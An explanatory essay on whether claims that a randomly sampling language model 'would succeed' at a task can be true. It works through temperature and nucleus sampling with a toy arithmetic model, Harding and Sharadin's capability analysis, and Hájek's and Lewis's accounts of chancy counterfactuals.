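# "Would Succeed" Claims About Randomly Sampled AI Models: Counterfactuals Under Chance

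## Sampling, success chances and the conditional behind a capability claim

A capability claim is a claim about what an AI model can do, such as add two-digit numbers, pass a bar exam or write a convincing phishing email. Someone who makes such a claim usually means more than that the model has done the task once. They mean roughly that the model would succeed if somebody gave it the task and it made a real attempt. Philosophers call a conditional about what would happen if something were the case a counterfactual. They have analysed human abilities in similar terms for more than a century.

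Language models fit this analysis badly in one respect, because they pick their words partly at random. Two people can ask the same unchanged model the same question, and one can get a right answer while the other gets a wrong one. "It would succeed" is then a claim about a chancy event. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that "would" claims about chancy events are false, even where success is very likely. If he is right, much of what evaluators report about AI models is false as worded. Evaluators could instead fix the random draws in advance, weaken "would" to "might", or state a chance of success.

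Which of these works depends a good deal on where exactly the chance comes in.

### From scores to a sampled answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit.

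The step from scores to probabilities uses a formula called the softmax. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it in this form:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Here uᵢ is the score of token i, t is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of the probabilities of tokens i and j is exp((uᵢ − uⱼ) / t), so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the two scores differ, raising the temperature moves this ratio closer to 1 and lowering it moves the ratio further from 1.

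Suppose someone asks a toy model for 23 + 34, and its vocabulary holds only two tokens, "57" and "47", each a complete answer. The score of "57" is higher than that of "47" by ln 9, about 2.2. At temperature 1 the odds in favour of the right answer are exp(ln 9) = 9 to 1, so its probability is 0.9. At any other positive temperature t the odds are 9^(1/t) to 1.

| Temperature | Odds, right to wrong | Chance of "57" | Chance of "47" |
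|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 0.9999999997 | about 3 in 10 billion |

For each draw, a generator supplies a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, numbers up to 0.9 give "57" and the rest give "47", so 0.42 produces the right answer and 0.95 the wrong one. The generator is an algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. Programmers call the draws pseudo-random because the same seed always yields the same sequence.

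However low the temperature goes, the wrong answer in the table never quite reaches zero, and this holds for any vocabulary and any scores. The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so at every positive temperature every token keeps some probability, including tokens that would make no sense at all. (Real computers round. At temperature 0.02 the chance of "47" would be around 2 in 10⁴⁸, which is smaller than the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store, and the software would treat it as zero. The strict claim is about the formula.)

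At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score. In the toy model this is always "57". But a low temperature favours the top-scoring token whether or not it is right. If the two scores were swapped, the chance of the right answer would be 0.25 at temperature 2, 0.1 at temperature 1, about 0.012 at temperature 0.5 and zero at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature makes a model more predictable, but it makes the model more accurate only where the model already favours the correct answer.

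The other way a token's probability can reach zero is truncation, in which the software discards part of the vocabulary before it draws. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold. (The threshold is usually called top-p, but this p is not the chance of success.) Every discarded token gets probability exactly 0, and the software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the toy model has a third token, so that "57" has probability 0.9, "47" has 0.095 and an irrelevant word has 0.005. A threshold of 0.99 keeps both numbers and drops the word. The chance of "57" rises slightly, to about 0.905, and the chance of the irrelevant word becomes exactly 0.

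Truncation is used because the probabilities of many unlikely tokens add up. If 50,000 tokens each had a probability of one in a million, one draw in twenty would land on one of them, and a text of a hundred tokens would almost certainly contain several. Holtzman and colleagues called this the "unreliable tail" and measured its effect on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They generated 5,000 passages, each continuing the opening of a real web document, and used the model's own probabilities to compare how surprising the passages and human text were. Text from untruncated sampling was more surprising than human text and tended towards gibberish. Methods that search for the most probable text produced less surprising text than humans do and got stuck in loops. Nucleus sampling came closest to human text on this measure.

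That is a small model from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about how heavy the tail is in a current one. Developers still truncate. In 2025, Anthropic announced in its *Release Notes* that it had lowered the default nucleus threshold for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors.

Users also can't always switch the randomness off. AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents how to run Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud, gives a temperature range of 0 to 1, with a default of 1. But AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, on a model launched in June 2026, says that developers may set the temperature only to 1 and the nucleus threshold only to at least 0.99 but below 1, or leave them unset, and can't use top-k. OpenAI seems to have a similar restriction. LiteLLM's *gpt 6 astra*, documentation for a third-party tool that passes requests to model providers,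 warns that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature. So evaluators can't avoid the problem by running some of the strongest models at temperature 0, at least through these services. A nucleus threshold of 0.99 wouldn't make the toy model deterministic at temperature 1 either, because "57" has a probability of only 0.9 and the software must keep "47" as well.

### The chance that a run succeeds

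Real answers have more than one token, and usually more than one form. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it. The success chance, p, is the sum of these products over every output that counts as correct:

p = Σ (over correct outputs y) Π (over positions i) P(yᵢ | question, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model outputs only "57" with probability 0.6, and otherwise begins "The answer is" and then produces "57" with probability 0.75. Its success chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9, the same as the toy model's, though no single output has that probability. The sum also includes any outputs that make a mistake partway through but end with the right answer.

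The success chance is the product of the per-token chances, so it can be low on a long task even when each token is very likely to be right. If only one sequence of a hundred tokens counts as correct, and each token has a 0.999 chance of being right, the success chance is about 0.905. For a thousand such tokens it is about 0.37.

Real tasks have too many possible outputs for anyone to compute this sum directly, so evaluators run the model repeatedly and count the successes. Each sampled attempt is called a run. The setup fixes the probabilities, and it consists of the weights (the numbers adjusted in training), the prompt, the decoding settings such as temperature and truncation, and any tools and limits. A model therefore has a success chance only relative to a setup. The toy model's is 0.9 at temperature 1 and 0.75 at temperature 2.

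The success chance also depends on which outputs the evaluator accepts. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin 2024) mentions a case in which GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates. The model had changed how it formatted its code, and the scoring rule could not handle the new format, so the measured success rate fell without evidence that the model had lost skill.

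Some researchers define capability directly as a chance of success, without using a conditional. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how reinforcement learning changes what models can solve, treats capability on a task as the model's probability of solving it and sorts tasks by that probability. Below a bound close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above a second bound, δ, the model solves the task reliably, and the paper uses δ to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. Tasks in between have mixed outcomes, and the paper treats them as the frontier of what the model is learning. The definition allows any δ above 0 and up to 1, so whether the toy model, with its 0.9 chance of success, can add 23 and 34 depends on the choice of δ.

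This account is simple and may be enough for many purposes, but a success chance doesn't show how the right output came about. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who instructs a model, "Whatever I ask, output 57", and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57. In a variant, the user tells the model to give a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question. If the model picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers, it has a success chance of 1 in 11 on this sum. Neither model is adding, so Harding and Sharadin bring back the conditional to rule such cases out.

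### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin's account derives from a simple analysis of human ability, in which a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces this analysis to David Hume and G. E. Moore, and lists many proposed counterexamples and repairs. Harding and Sharadin borrow its form without defending it as a theory of human ability.

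Harding and Sharadin build up to their version of the conditional from cruder ones. An evaluator who asks a model one question and credits it with an ability if the answer is right will reward luck. They imagine a system, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and draws every token with equal probability from the whole vocabulary. UNIFORM can produce any text, including a correct proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM, which seems right. So ability requires reliable success over a range of questions, and the mere possibility of success is not enough.

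A capability claim also can't require success under all conditions. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery will make mistakes in bad light, and a model that can solve a problem may fail when the prompt is poor. This suggests that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning work with something like this account, but they object that it counts coincidental success as ability. A model that has memorised the answers to a test passes it reliably, just as a model instructed to output 57 gets 23 + 34 right.

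Their own definition adds an "if". It assumes a fixed way of testing the task, made up of a set of questions (they call them queries) and a rule for what counts as success. A model can do the task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following conditional reliably holds across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task.

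"Directed at the task" plays the role for models that "trying" plays for humans. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as a convenient label and take no position on whether models really try. In their behavioural test, an output counts as directed at adding if it changes when someone changes the numbers and stays the same when someone merely rephrases the question. An adding model should change its answer if 23 is replaced with 24, but not if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that outputs 57 on instruction fails the first check, and the model that picks a random number fails the second. The test is deliberately minimal. It can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the wording changes the question.

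The wording of this test does not allow for sampling. Suppose an evaluator asks the toy model the same question twice at temperature 1, in different words and with a fresh draw each time. The two answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the other 18 per cent of cases, the output changes when the question is merely rephrased. Read literally, the test then implies that the model is doing something other than adding. The evaluator could avoid this problem by comparing whole distributions of outputs or by using the same random draw for both questions.

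The definition seems to have the second option built in. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which maps a list of tokens to a list of scores. They count everything around that function as background conditions: the splitting of text into tokens, the prompt format, the temperature, the sampling method, and the implementation of that method, such as the choice of random seed. A setup, as defined above, leaves the seed open, so p lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Their background conditions include the seed, so once those conditions and the query are fixed, the output is determined.

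With the seed fixed as one of the conditions, "reliably" refers to success across different queries, such as 23 + 34, 61 + 18 and 45 + 27, because repeated runs on one query would give identical results. The toy model's 0.9 chance of success has no obvious place in the definition. The model succeeds on 23 + 34 under a seed that yields a draw of 0.42 and fails under one that yields 0.95. The definition requires only that *some* set of conditions work, so an evaluator free to choose the seed could present a lucky draw as an ability. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin note that the threshold varies with the capability, and that for something like hate speech a single success may be cause for concern.

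Elsewhere in the paper, Harding and Sharadin describe chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, as raising the probability that the model succeeds when it tries. They also suggest measuring how available an action is to a model by the total probability of the output strings that count as performing it, which is the same kind of sum as a success chance. They seem to treat success as a matter of chance in their examples but as settled in their definition. They don't resolve this, and they may not need to for the paper's main purpose of ruling out coincidences.

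The "if" is also loose. The paper's short statement of the view is that a model has a capability when it "would reliably succeed" if it tried, which is a claim about what would happen. The definition itself uses plain "if … then", and Harding and Sharadin recommend that evaluators run the queries, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and measure how often the rest succeed. These readings hardly differ when there are plenty of attempts, but they differ when there are none. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that it never attempts any, under any prompt. There is then no success rate to measure. "If it tried, it would" might still be true, although they say they would be inclined to call the ability gone, and they aren't sure the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case. (They point to a repair from the literature on human ability,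 which also requires that some action by which the model would succeed be practically available to it.) A claim about how a model would do at something it never attempts is a counterfactual, so it needs an account of when counterfactuals are true.

### Would, might and the closest worlds

A would-counterfactual has the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", which David Lewis wrote as A □→ C. A might-counterfactual, A ◇→ C, replaces "would" with "might". Some theorists take the two to be duals, so that A ◇→ C means exactly "it is not the case that A □→ not-C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this equivalence controversial. For the toy model, let A be "someone runs it on 23 + 34 at temperature 1" and C be "it answers 57". Then A □→ C is the sentence "if someone ran it, it would answer correctly".

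Despite the name, the "if" part of a counterfactual can be true. For example, a doctor can reason that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show exactly the symptoms he is showing, and conclude that Jones probably did take it. So a counterfactual about a model's run can be appropriate whether or not the run takes place.

It is hard to say what makes such a sentence true. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" depends on the match being dry and on there being oxygen in the room, and no one can list everything it depends on. Around 1970, Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both addressed this with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On their rule, A □→ C is true when C is true in all the A-worlds (worlds where A is true) closest to the actual world. Lewis measured closeness by similarity. Worlds where someone strikes the match in a vacuum are further away than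 worlds where someone strikes it here, so they don't count against the sentence.

Lewis's fuller statement allows for the possibility that there are no closest A-worlds, only closer and closer ones without end. It makes A □→ C true if some world where both A and C hold is closer than any world where A holds and C fails, or, trivially, if there are no A-worlds to consider. If A-worlds can't keep getting closer without end, the two statements agree, and the simple one is enough for the toy model.

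The rule explains why adding detail to the "if" part can reverse the verdict. It can be true both that the match would light if I struck it and that it would not light if I struck it in a room without oxygen. Likewise, under the rule, the toy model would answer 57 if someone ran it at temperature 0, and 47 if someone ran it at temperature 1 and the draw came out at 0.95. Neither result settles what the model would answer if someone ran it at temperature 1 and the draw were left unspecified.

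In the closest worlds for that sentence, the weights are the same as in the actual world, the prompt is 23 + 34, the temperature is 1, and no electrical fault corrupts the calculation. This description doesn't specify the random draw. In some worlds that fit it, the number drawn is below 0.9 and the model answers 57, and in others the number is above 0.9 and the model answers 47. If the closest worlds include both kinds, the rule makes "it would answer correctly" false. If they include only worlds where the model answers 57, the sentence is true.

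## The argument that "would succeed" is false whenever failure has a chance

Hájek thinks that "it would answer correctly" is false here, and that it stays false however small the chance of a wrong answer. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, a manuscript that was in circulation by 2007, argues for this with coins, lotteries and billiard balls. A model sampling at a positive temperature has the feature these cases share, which is that the same starting conditions can lead to more than one outcome. (Strictly, a seed determines the draws of a pseudo-random generator. But Hájek has a parallel argument for sentences whose "if" part leaves such details open, so a sentence that doesn't mention the seed is in much the same position as one about a coin.)

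### A coin that nobody tossed

Suppose the toss of a coin would be truly chancy, and nobody ever tosses it. Hájek holds that "if someone tossed this coin, it would land heads" is false. He supports this with a story from Stalnaker about Tweedledee and Tweedledum. In one version they toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is convinced it landed heads and Tweedledum that it landed tails. Neither has a reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the other version someone runs off with the coin before the toss, and the two argue about how it would have landed. Here there is little temptation to think one of them must be right.

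If someone runs the toy model on 23 + 34 and deletes the answer unread, the answer was either 57 or 47, so a person who guesses 57 is right or wrong. If nobody runs it, there is no answer for the guess to match. The chance of 57 is 0.9, and on Hájek's view nothing further settles which answer the model would have given. If some hidden fact did settle it, the run wouldn't have been chancy.

Stalnaker concludes that neither Tweedledee nor Tweedledum is right about the untossed coin. Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong. He contrasts them with two people arguing over whether a bluish-green car is blue or green, a question that may have no definite answer because the colour is a borderline case. With the untossed coin, he thinks, there is definitely no fact that favours heads over tails, so the claim that it would land heads is false. For capability claims, the choice between "false"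 and "neither true nor false" matters little, because an evaluator who reports that a model would succeed wants the report to be true, and on either view it is not.

Most people would probably accept this for a fair coin. But Hájek also applies it to a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails, which is much harder to accept.

### Why a high chance doesn't help

The natural objection is that "would succeed" is true if success is likely enough. Hájek turns this into a principle using a threshold t that counts as a high chance: if C would have a chance above t if A were the case, then A □→ C. He shows that this principle conflicts with agglomeration, the rule that if A □→ B and A □→ C, then A □→ (B and C).

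Let the threshold t be 0.8, which is below the toy model's 0.9. Let A be "someone runs the toy model 16 times on 23 + 34 at temperature 1, with a fresh draw each time".

1. If A were the case, run 1 would have a 0.9 chance of success. This is above 0.8, so by the principle run 1 would succeed.
2. The same reasoning applies to each of runs 2 to 16.
3. By agglomeration, all 16 runs would succeed.
4. The chance that all 16 succeed is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.185, so the chance that at least one fails is about 0.815. This is also above 0.8, so by the principle at least one run would fail.
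5. By agglomeration again, all 16 runs would succeed and at least one of them would fail.

The last line is a contradiction, and someone could run the model 16 times, so some part of the reasoning is wrong. Even line 3 is hard to believe, since the expected number of failures in 16 runs is 1.6.

Raising the threshold doesn't remove the conflict. For any threshold t below 1, Hájek picks a success chance p between t and 1, and then enough runs, n, that the chance of at least one failure, 1 − pⁿ, is also greater than t.

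| Threshold t | Success chance p | Runs needed for a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 919 |
| 0.999 | 0.9995 | 13,813 |
| 0.999999999 | 0.9999999997 (the toy model at temperature 0.1) | about 72 billion |

His own example is a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads, tossed 100 million times. Someone who says that each toss would land heads has to say that there would be no tails. But the expected number of tails is 100, and the chance of getting none is about 3.7 in 10⁴⁴.

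So either the principle or agglomeration is false, and Hájek keeps agglomeration. It holds in both Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics because if B and C are each true in all the closest A-worlds, then "B and C" is true in all of them. Hájek points out in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) that this does not depend on similarity. A rule based only on the ugliest A-worlds would also satisfy agglomeration.

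The 2025 paper also gives its own truth condition: A □→ C is true if and only if the chance of C given A, taken shortly before the time that A concerns, is exactly 1. On this account, plain "would" means "would certainly". Agglomeration is valid because two events that each have chance 1 also have chance 1 together. With a lower threshold it can fail, because the chance of both events can be lower than the chance of either one. For example, the chance that two runs of the toy model both succeed is only 0.81.

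The 16 runs alone don't prove this. They show that a high chance of success isn't enough to make "would succeed" true, but it could still be that 14 particular runs would succeed while, say, runs 5 and 11 would fail. Hájek answers that nothing could make runs 5 and 11 the ones that would fail, since all 16 have the same setup and the same chance. Some philosophers accept brute facts of this kind, so the argument won't persuade them.

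### Lotteries and Cournot's principle

A shorter version of the argument uses a fair lottery with n tickets, in which each ticket has a 1 − 1/n chance of losing. With enough tickets, that chance exceeds any given threshold below 1. By the principle, ticket 1 would lose, ticket 2 would lose, and so on. By agglomeration, every ticket would lose, which contradicts the fact that the lottery has a winner.

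When a model picks a whole number from 50 to 60 with equal chances, as in a lottery with eleven tickets, each number has a chance of about 0.91 of not being picked. If the threshold t is 0.8, it is true that the model would not output 50, true that it would not output 51, and so on up to 60, even though it has to output one of them.

The toy model looks different, because one answer is nine times as likely as the other. Hájek replies that the same outcomes can make up a fair lottery if someone divides them more finely. Divide the generator's range, from 0 to 1, into ten equal bands. Nine of them give 57 and the last gives 47. The draw has a 0.9 chance of missing any particular band. Someone who says that the model wouldn't answer 47, on the ground that the chance is only 0.1, must then say that the draw wouldn't fall in any of the other nine bands either. The model would give no answer at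 all. This version needs only a single run. (Hájek's own example is a rigged lottery in which one ticket has a 0.9 chance of winning and a million others share the rest. He splits the favoured ticket's chance among nine million numbered balls.)

The possible outputs of real models are already finely divided. A model can word a correct proof in an enormous number of ways, and each exact wording has a tiny chance, which may well be smaller than the chance of a particular short wrong answer. If a tiny chance were enough for "would not", the model would not produce any of the correct proofs.

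Cournot's principle is the claim that an improbable event will not happen. Hájek counts Andrey Kolmogorov and Émile Borel, two founders of modern probability theory, among its supporters. Lotteries seem to refute it, because if you tell every ticket-holder that she will lose, you will be wrong about one of them. Supporters can respond by setting the threshold for "improbable" below the odds of any lottery that ever takes place. Borel suggested 10⁻⁵⁰. Hájek thinks this is nowhere near low enough, since one day's roulette results in Las Vegas, taken together, are less likely than that. A text of 1,100 tokens, each drawn with probability 0.9, is also below Borel's threshold, with a probability of about 5 in 10⁵¹, and language models produce texts of that length all the time.

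The "would" version of the principle is harder to defend than the original. There is presumably a largest lottery that anyone will ever hold, but someone could always hold a larger one, so no bar above zero is low enough. A person who predicts that actual tickets will lose can also check the results and find that they were right nearly every time, but nobody can check a prediction about a run that never takes place.

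### "Might fail" against "would succeed"

Hájek also argues for this conclusion without using thresholds. If someone ran the toy model, it might answer 47. That seems plainly true, since 47 has a chance of 0.1. If "would" and "might" are duals, as Lewis holds, then "it would succeed" is false. *Most Counterfactuals are False* (Salerno 2007), a blog post on Hájek's manuscript, reduces the argument to two steps. Any chance of A without C, however small, makes "if A, might not C" true, and that in turn makes "if A, would C" false.

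Duality is controversial, but Hájek needs only part of it, that the two sentences can't both be true. Something is wrong with saying "if someone ran this model, it might answer 47, and it would answer 57". The philosopher Keith DeRose calls such pairs inescapable clashes, but people disagree about what is wrong with them. The two halves may contradict each other, or they may only be odd to say together, like "it's raining and I don't believe it's raining", which could be true.

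Hájek thinks "it would answer 57" and "it might answer 47" contradict each other. The first allows the run to go in many ways, fast or slow, today or tomorrow, but 57 comes out in all of them. The second allows at least one way in which 57 doesn't come out. He also notices that if someone says "it might not answer 57" and continues "and furthermore, it's not true that it would", the second remark adds nothing, as we should expect if the first already implies it. People also naturally say "it might not" to disagree with someone who says that it would, or to explain why they are taking back their own claim. Finally, a past wrong answer supports "might fail" and seems to count against "would succeed" to the same extent.

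I don't think all of these carry equal weight, and the points about disagreement and retraction look weakest.

DeRose's rival account explains them too. On his account, "it might answer 47" means roughly "for all I know, it would answer 47", and anyone who flatly asserts that it would answer 57 presents herself as knowing that it would. Both sentences could be true, but nobody could properly assert them together.

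Hájek replies that the pair still clashes when someone only thinks or supposes it, without asserting anything. He adds that someone who knows that a coin is chancy can accept "it might land tails" and reject "for all I know, it would land tails". This second reply assumes that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would land, so it won't persuade anyone who believes in such facts. Finally, he objects that DeRose's account implies that nobody should assert most everyday "would" sentences, because the speaker can't know them, yet people assert them constantly. If Hájek is right, "would succeed" is false of a model that might fail. If DeRose is right, an evaluator who knows that the model might fail isn't entitled to assert that it would succeed.

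The premise about chance needs careful wording. Schwarz's *Kocurek on chance and would* discusses a problem that Alexander Kocurek noticed. Suppose the premise is "if someone ran the model, there would be a chance of 47", and "it might answer 47" follows from it. Then "if someone ran the model and it answered 57, there would be a chance of 47" also seems true, because the 57 came from a random draw. By the same steps, "if someone ran the model and it answered 57, it would answer 57" would be false, but that sentence is trivially true. Schwarz fixes this by using the actual chance of 47 conditional on the whole "if" part. That chance is 0.1 given a run and zero given a run that produces 57, so the unwanted conclusion no longer follows. Hájek's 2025 truth condition has this form.

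### Which claims about models come out false

The table applies that truth condition to the toy model and to UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary system that draws every token with equal probability.

| Setup | Success chance | "It would succeed" | "It would fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, temperature 0 | 1 | True | False |
| Toy model, temperature 0.1 | 0.9999999997 | False | False |
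| Toy model, temperature 1 | 0.9 | False | False |
| Toy model with its two scores swapped, temperature 1 | 0.1 | False | False |
| UNIFORM, one particular ten-token answer | about 1 in 10⁴⁷ | False | False |

"Would succeed" and "would fail" are both false of a model that fails 3 times in 10 billion and of one that fails 9 times in 10. It is also false that UNIFORM would fail, although it would need something like 10⁴⁷ attempts to succeed. Because both claims are false in four of the five rows, Hájek must, and does, reject conditional excluded middle, the principle that one or the other must be true.

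Changing a decoding setting can change whether "it would succeed" is true, even if the weights stay the same. At temperature 1, a nucleus threshold of 0.85 keeps only "57", so its chance is 1 and the claim is true. With a threshold of 0.99, failure still has a chance, so the claim remains false.

Adding "reliably", as Harding and Sharadin do, doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose "would reliably succeed" means the model would get at least 80 of 100 sums right, and the toy model has an independent 0.9 chance of getting each sum right. Its chance of getting at least 80 right is about 0.9992, still less than 1.

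The first row is true only if the hardware is perfect. Hájek applies his argument to physical objects too. Quantum mechanics gives a billiard ball a tiny chance of passing straight through the ball it should have hit, so he denies that the second ball would roll. A memory fault could likewise change a model's answer at temperature 0. On the strictest reading, then, even the claim that a pocket calculator would add 23 and 34 correctly is false. Since the argument applies to calculators too, it tells us very little about AI models in particular. It does suggest that "would succeed", read strictly, can't separate reliable systems from unreliable ones.

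### Why people say it anyway

Hájek accepts that people will go on saying such things, and he thinks they are often right to. He thinks we make rounding errors, treating very likely outcomes as certain and very unlikely ones as impossible. "If I jumped, I would come down" is false, but a similar sentence is true, such as "if I jumped, I would come down with a chance of 0.99999993", or more loosely "with a very high chance". (He has some doubts about whether even these are true.) The true sentence makes it reasonable to assert the false one, much as it is reasonable to say that it's two o'clock when your watch reads 1:58. How high the chance must be can vary with the context, but in his view the original sentence is false in every context.

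A high chance of an outcome does not always justify saying that it would happen. In a million-ticket lottery, a ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing, but most people who say "If I bought a lottery ticket, it would lose" will take it back when someone reminds them that the ticket might win, which is the reason for buying one.

This lets an evaluator say that the toy model at temperature 0.1 would add 23 and 34 correctly, with a rounding error of 3 in 10 billion. At temperature 1 the error is 0.1, which may be tolerable in a casual remark about a quiz but is surely too large for a claim about a medical dose. But the evaluator has to know roughly what the success chance is before she can decide whether she may say "would succeed". If she then says "would succeed" instead of giving the rough chance, she tells her readers less than she could, because they can't see how much she rounded.

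Rounded claims also can't safely be combined. Agglomeration preserves truth, but it can combine claims that are each acceptable to assert into one that isn't. Suppose a task has 16 steps, and a model has an independent 0.9 chance of getting each one right. If 0.9 is good enough for casual purposes, an evaluator may say of each step that the model would get it right. A reader who combines the 16 statements by agglomeration, which Hájek accepts, will conclude that the model would complete the task, although its chance of doing so is 0.185.

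The argument is a bigger problem for definitions than for casual remarks. Someone who says that a cup would break can accept that the sentence is slightly false. But if a philosopher defines a thing by a counterfactual, the counterfactual has to be true for the thing to exist. Hájek raises this problem for analyses of causation, knowledge and dispositions, and he concludes that the analyses are probably at fault, since the world plainly contains causes and knowledge. The same problem arises if we define a model as having a capability only if it would succeed when it tried. Either almost no sampled model has any capabilities, or the definition needs different words. The plain "if … then" in Harding and Sharadin's formal definition partly avoids the problem, but it doesn't help with a model that never makes an attempt.

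## Can unlikely failures be ignored as remote possibilities?

Under Lewis's rule, "it would answer correctly" is false of the toy model only if it answers 47 in some of the closest worlds where someone runs it. A defender of "would" can argue that it never does so in the closest worlds, perhaps because worlds where something improbable goes wrong are further away than worlds where things go as expected. Lewis took this approach himself when he extended his theory to chancy laws, and later philosophers have tried to repair it or do without it.

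### Lewis's quasi-miracles

Lewis first spelled out closeness for worlds with deterministic laws. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, quotes his list of priorities. In order of importance, a close world:

1. avoids big, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature;
2. matches the actual world perfectly over as large a region of space and time as possible;
3. avoids even small, local violations of law;
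4. resembles the actual world approximately in other ways, though Lewis gives this little or no weight.

Lewis's list fails when the laws are chancy. Suppose a man walks along a cliff one day and plays football the next. If he had thrown himself off, there would have been a tiny chance of quantum events putting everything back exactly as it actually was. That would break no law, and the resulting world would match ours perfectly from then on. By Lewis's list, this is the closest world in which he jumps. The list therefore implies that if he had thrown himself off the cliff, he would have played football the next day, which Williams calls absurd.

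In a postscript published in 1986, Lewis called the freak recovery a quasi-miracle, an event that breaks no law but is a remarkable coincidence, in which chance outcomes "seem to conspire to produce a pattern". He held that a quasi-miracle makes a world less similar to ours, much as a real miracle would. Low probability alone doesn't make an event a quasi-miracle. Every exact sequence of 100 fair coin tosses is equally improbable, but 100 heads is remarkable in a way that a jumbled sequence isn't. The truth condition stays the same (A □→ C is true when C holds in all the closest A-worlds), but worlds with quasi-miracles are no longer among the closest.

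This makes everyday counterfactuals true. If someone dropped a plate, it would fall to the floor, because its flying off sideways would be a quasi-miracle.

Lewis's appeal to quasi-miracles doesn't help the toy model at temperature 1. A wrong answer with a chance of 0.1 isn't a quasi-miracle, so worlds where the model answers 47 are as close as worlds where it answers 57, and "it would answer correctly" is still false. At temperature 0.1, where the chance of 47 is about 3 in 10 billion, the verdict is unclear. Lewis says that low probability alone doesn't make a quasi-miracle, and one wrong number is hardly a pattern. But a plate flying sideways isn't much of a pattern either, and the proposal is meant to treat that as remote.

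Hájek objects that Lewis penalises such events twice, once for their low chance and again for being remarkable. The laws of physics include chances but not degrees of remarkableness. What counts as remarkable also seems to depend on what people find surprising, which is an odd basis for facts about how plates and coins would behave.

### Clever monkeys and dull worlds

Williams discusses each of the objections to quasi-miracles that the philosopher John Hawthorne raised in 2005. In the first, a monkey's brain is in a state that gives it a 20 per cent chance of typing a readable dissertation if it starts typing now, so it is wrong to say that it would type junk. But there are very many exact ways to type a dissertation, and each is a quasi-miracle because it is both improbable and remarkable. On the quasi-miracle account, the monkey therefore types junk in all the closest worlds.

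The monkey example also works with a language model. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of proving a theorem that nobody expected a machine to prove. Each exact wording of the proof has a tiny chance, and most people would find it remarkable for a machine to produce it. Lewis's theory then implies that the model would fail. Williams points out that the problem would remain even if the chance of success were close to 1.

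He thinks the best reply is to count an event as remarkable only if it would surprise someone who knew all the relevant facts, including the chances. A fully informed observer would not be surprised by the proof. But this defines closeness partly by what an observer *would* find surprising, which is itself a counterfactual, and Lewis wanted to explain counterfactuals without relying on other counterfactuals.

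Hawthorne's most damaging objection concerns large numbers of trials. Suppose ten wrong answers in a row from the toy model, which have a chance of 1 in 10 billion, would be a quasi-miracle, and suppose someone ran a trillion separate batches of ten. Lewis's theory implies of each batch that it would not be all wrong, because an all-wrong batch would make a world less close to the actual one. By agglomeration, no batch would be all wrong. But the expected number of all-wrong batches is 100, and the chance of getting none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. (Hawthorne's version has a vast number of coins, each tossed a million times.) Hájek, crediting Hawthorne, concludes more generally that the closest worlds would all be dull. They would contain enormous numbers of coin tosses, lotteries and typing monkeys without anything striking ever coming of them, which would itself be a remarkable coincidence.

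Williams rejects the defense that a quasi-miracle somewhere in a trillion batches is unremarkable because it is expected. An audience at a horror film expects murders, yet the first one can still surprise them. Similarly, a particular all-wrong batch is remarkable even if it is no surprise that there is one somewhere.

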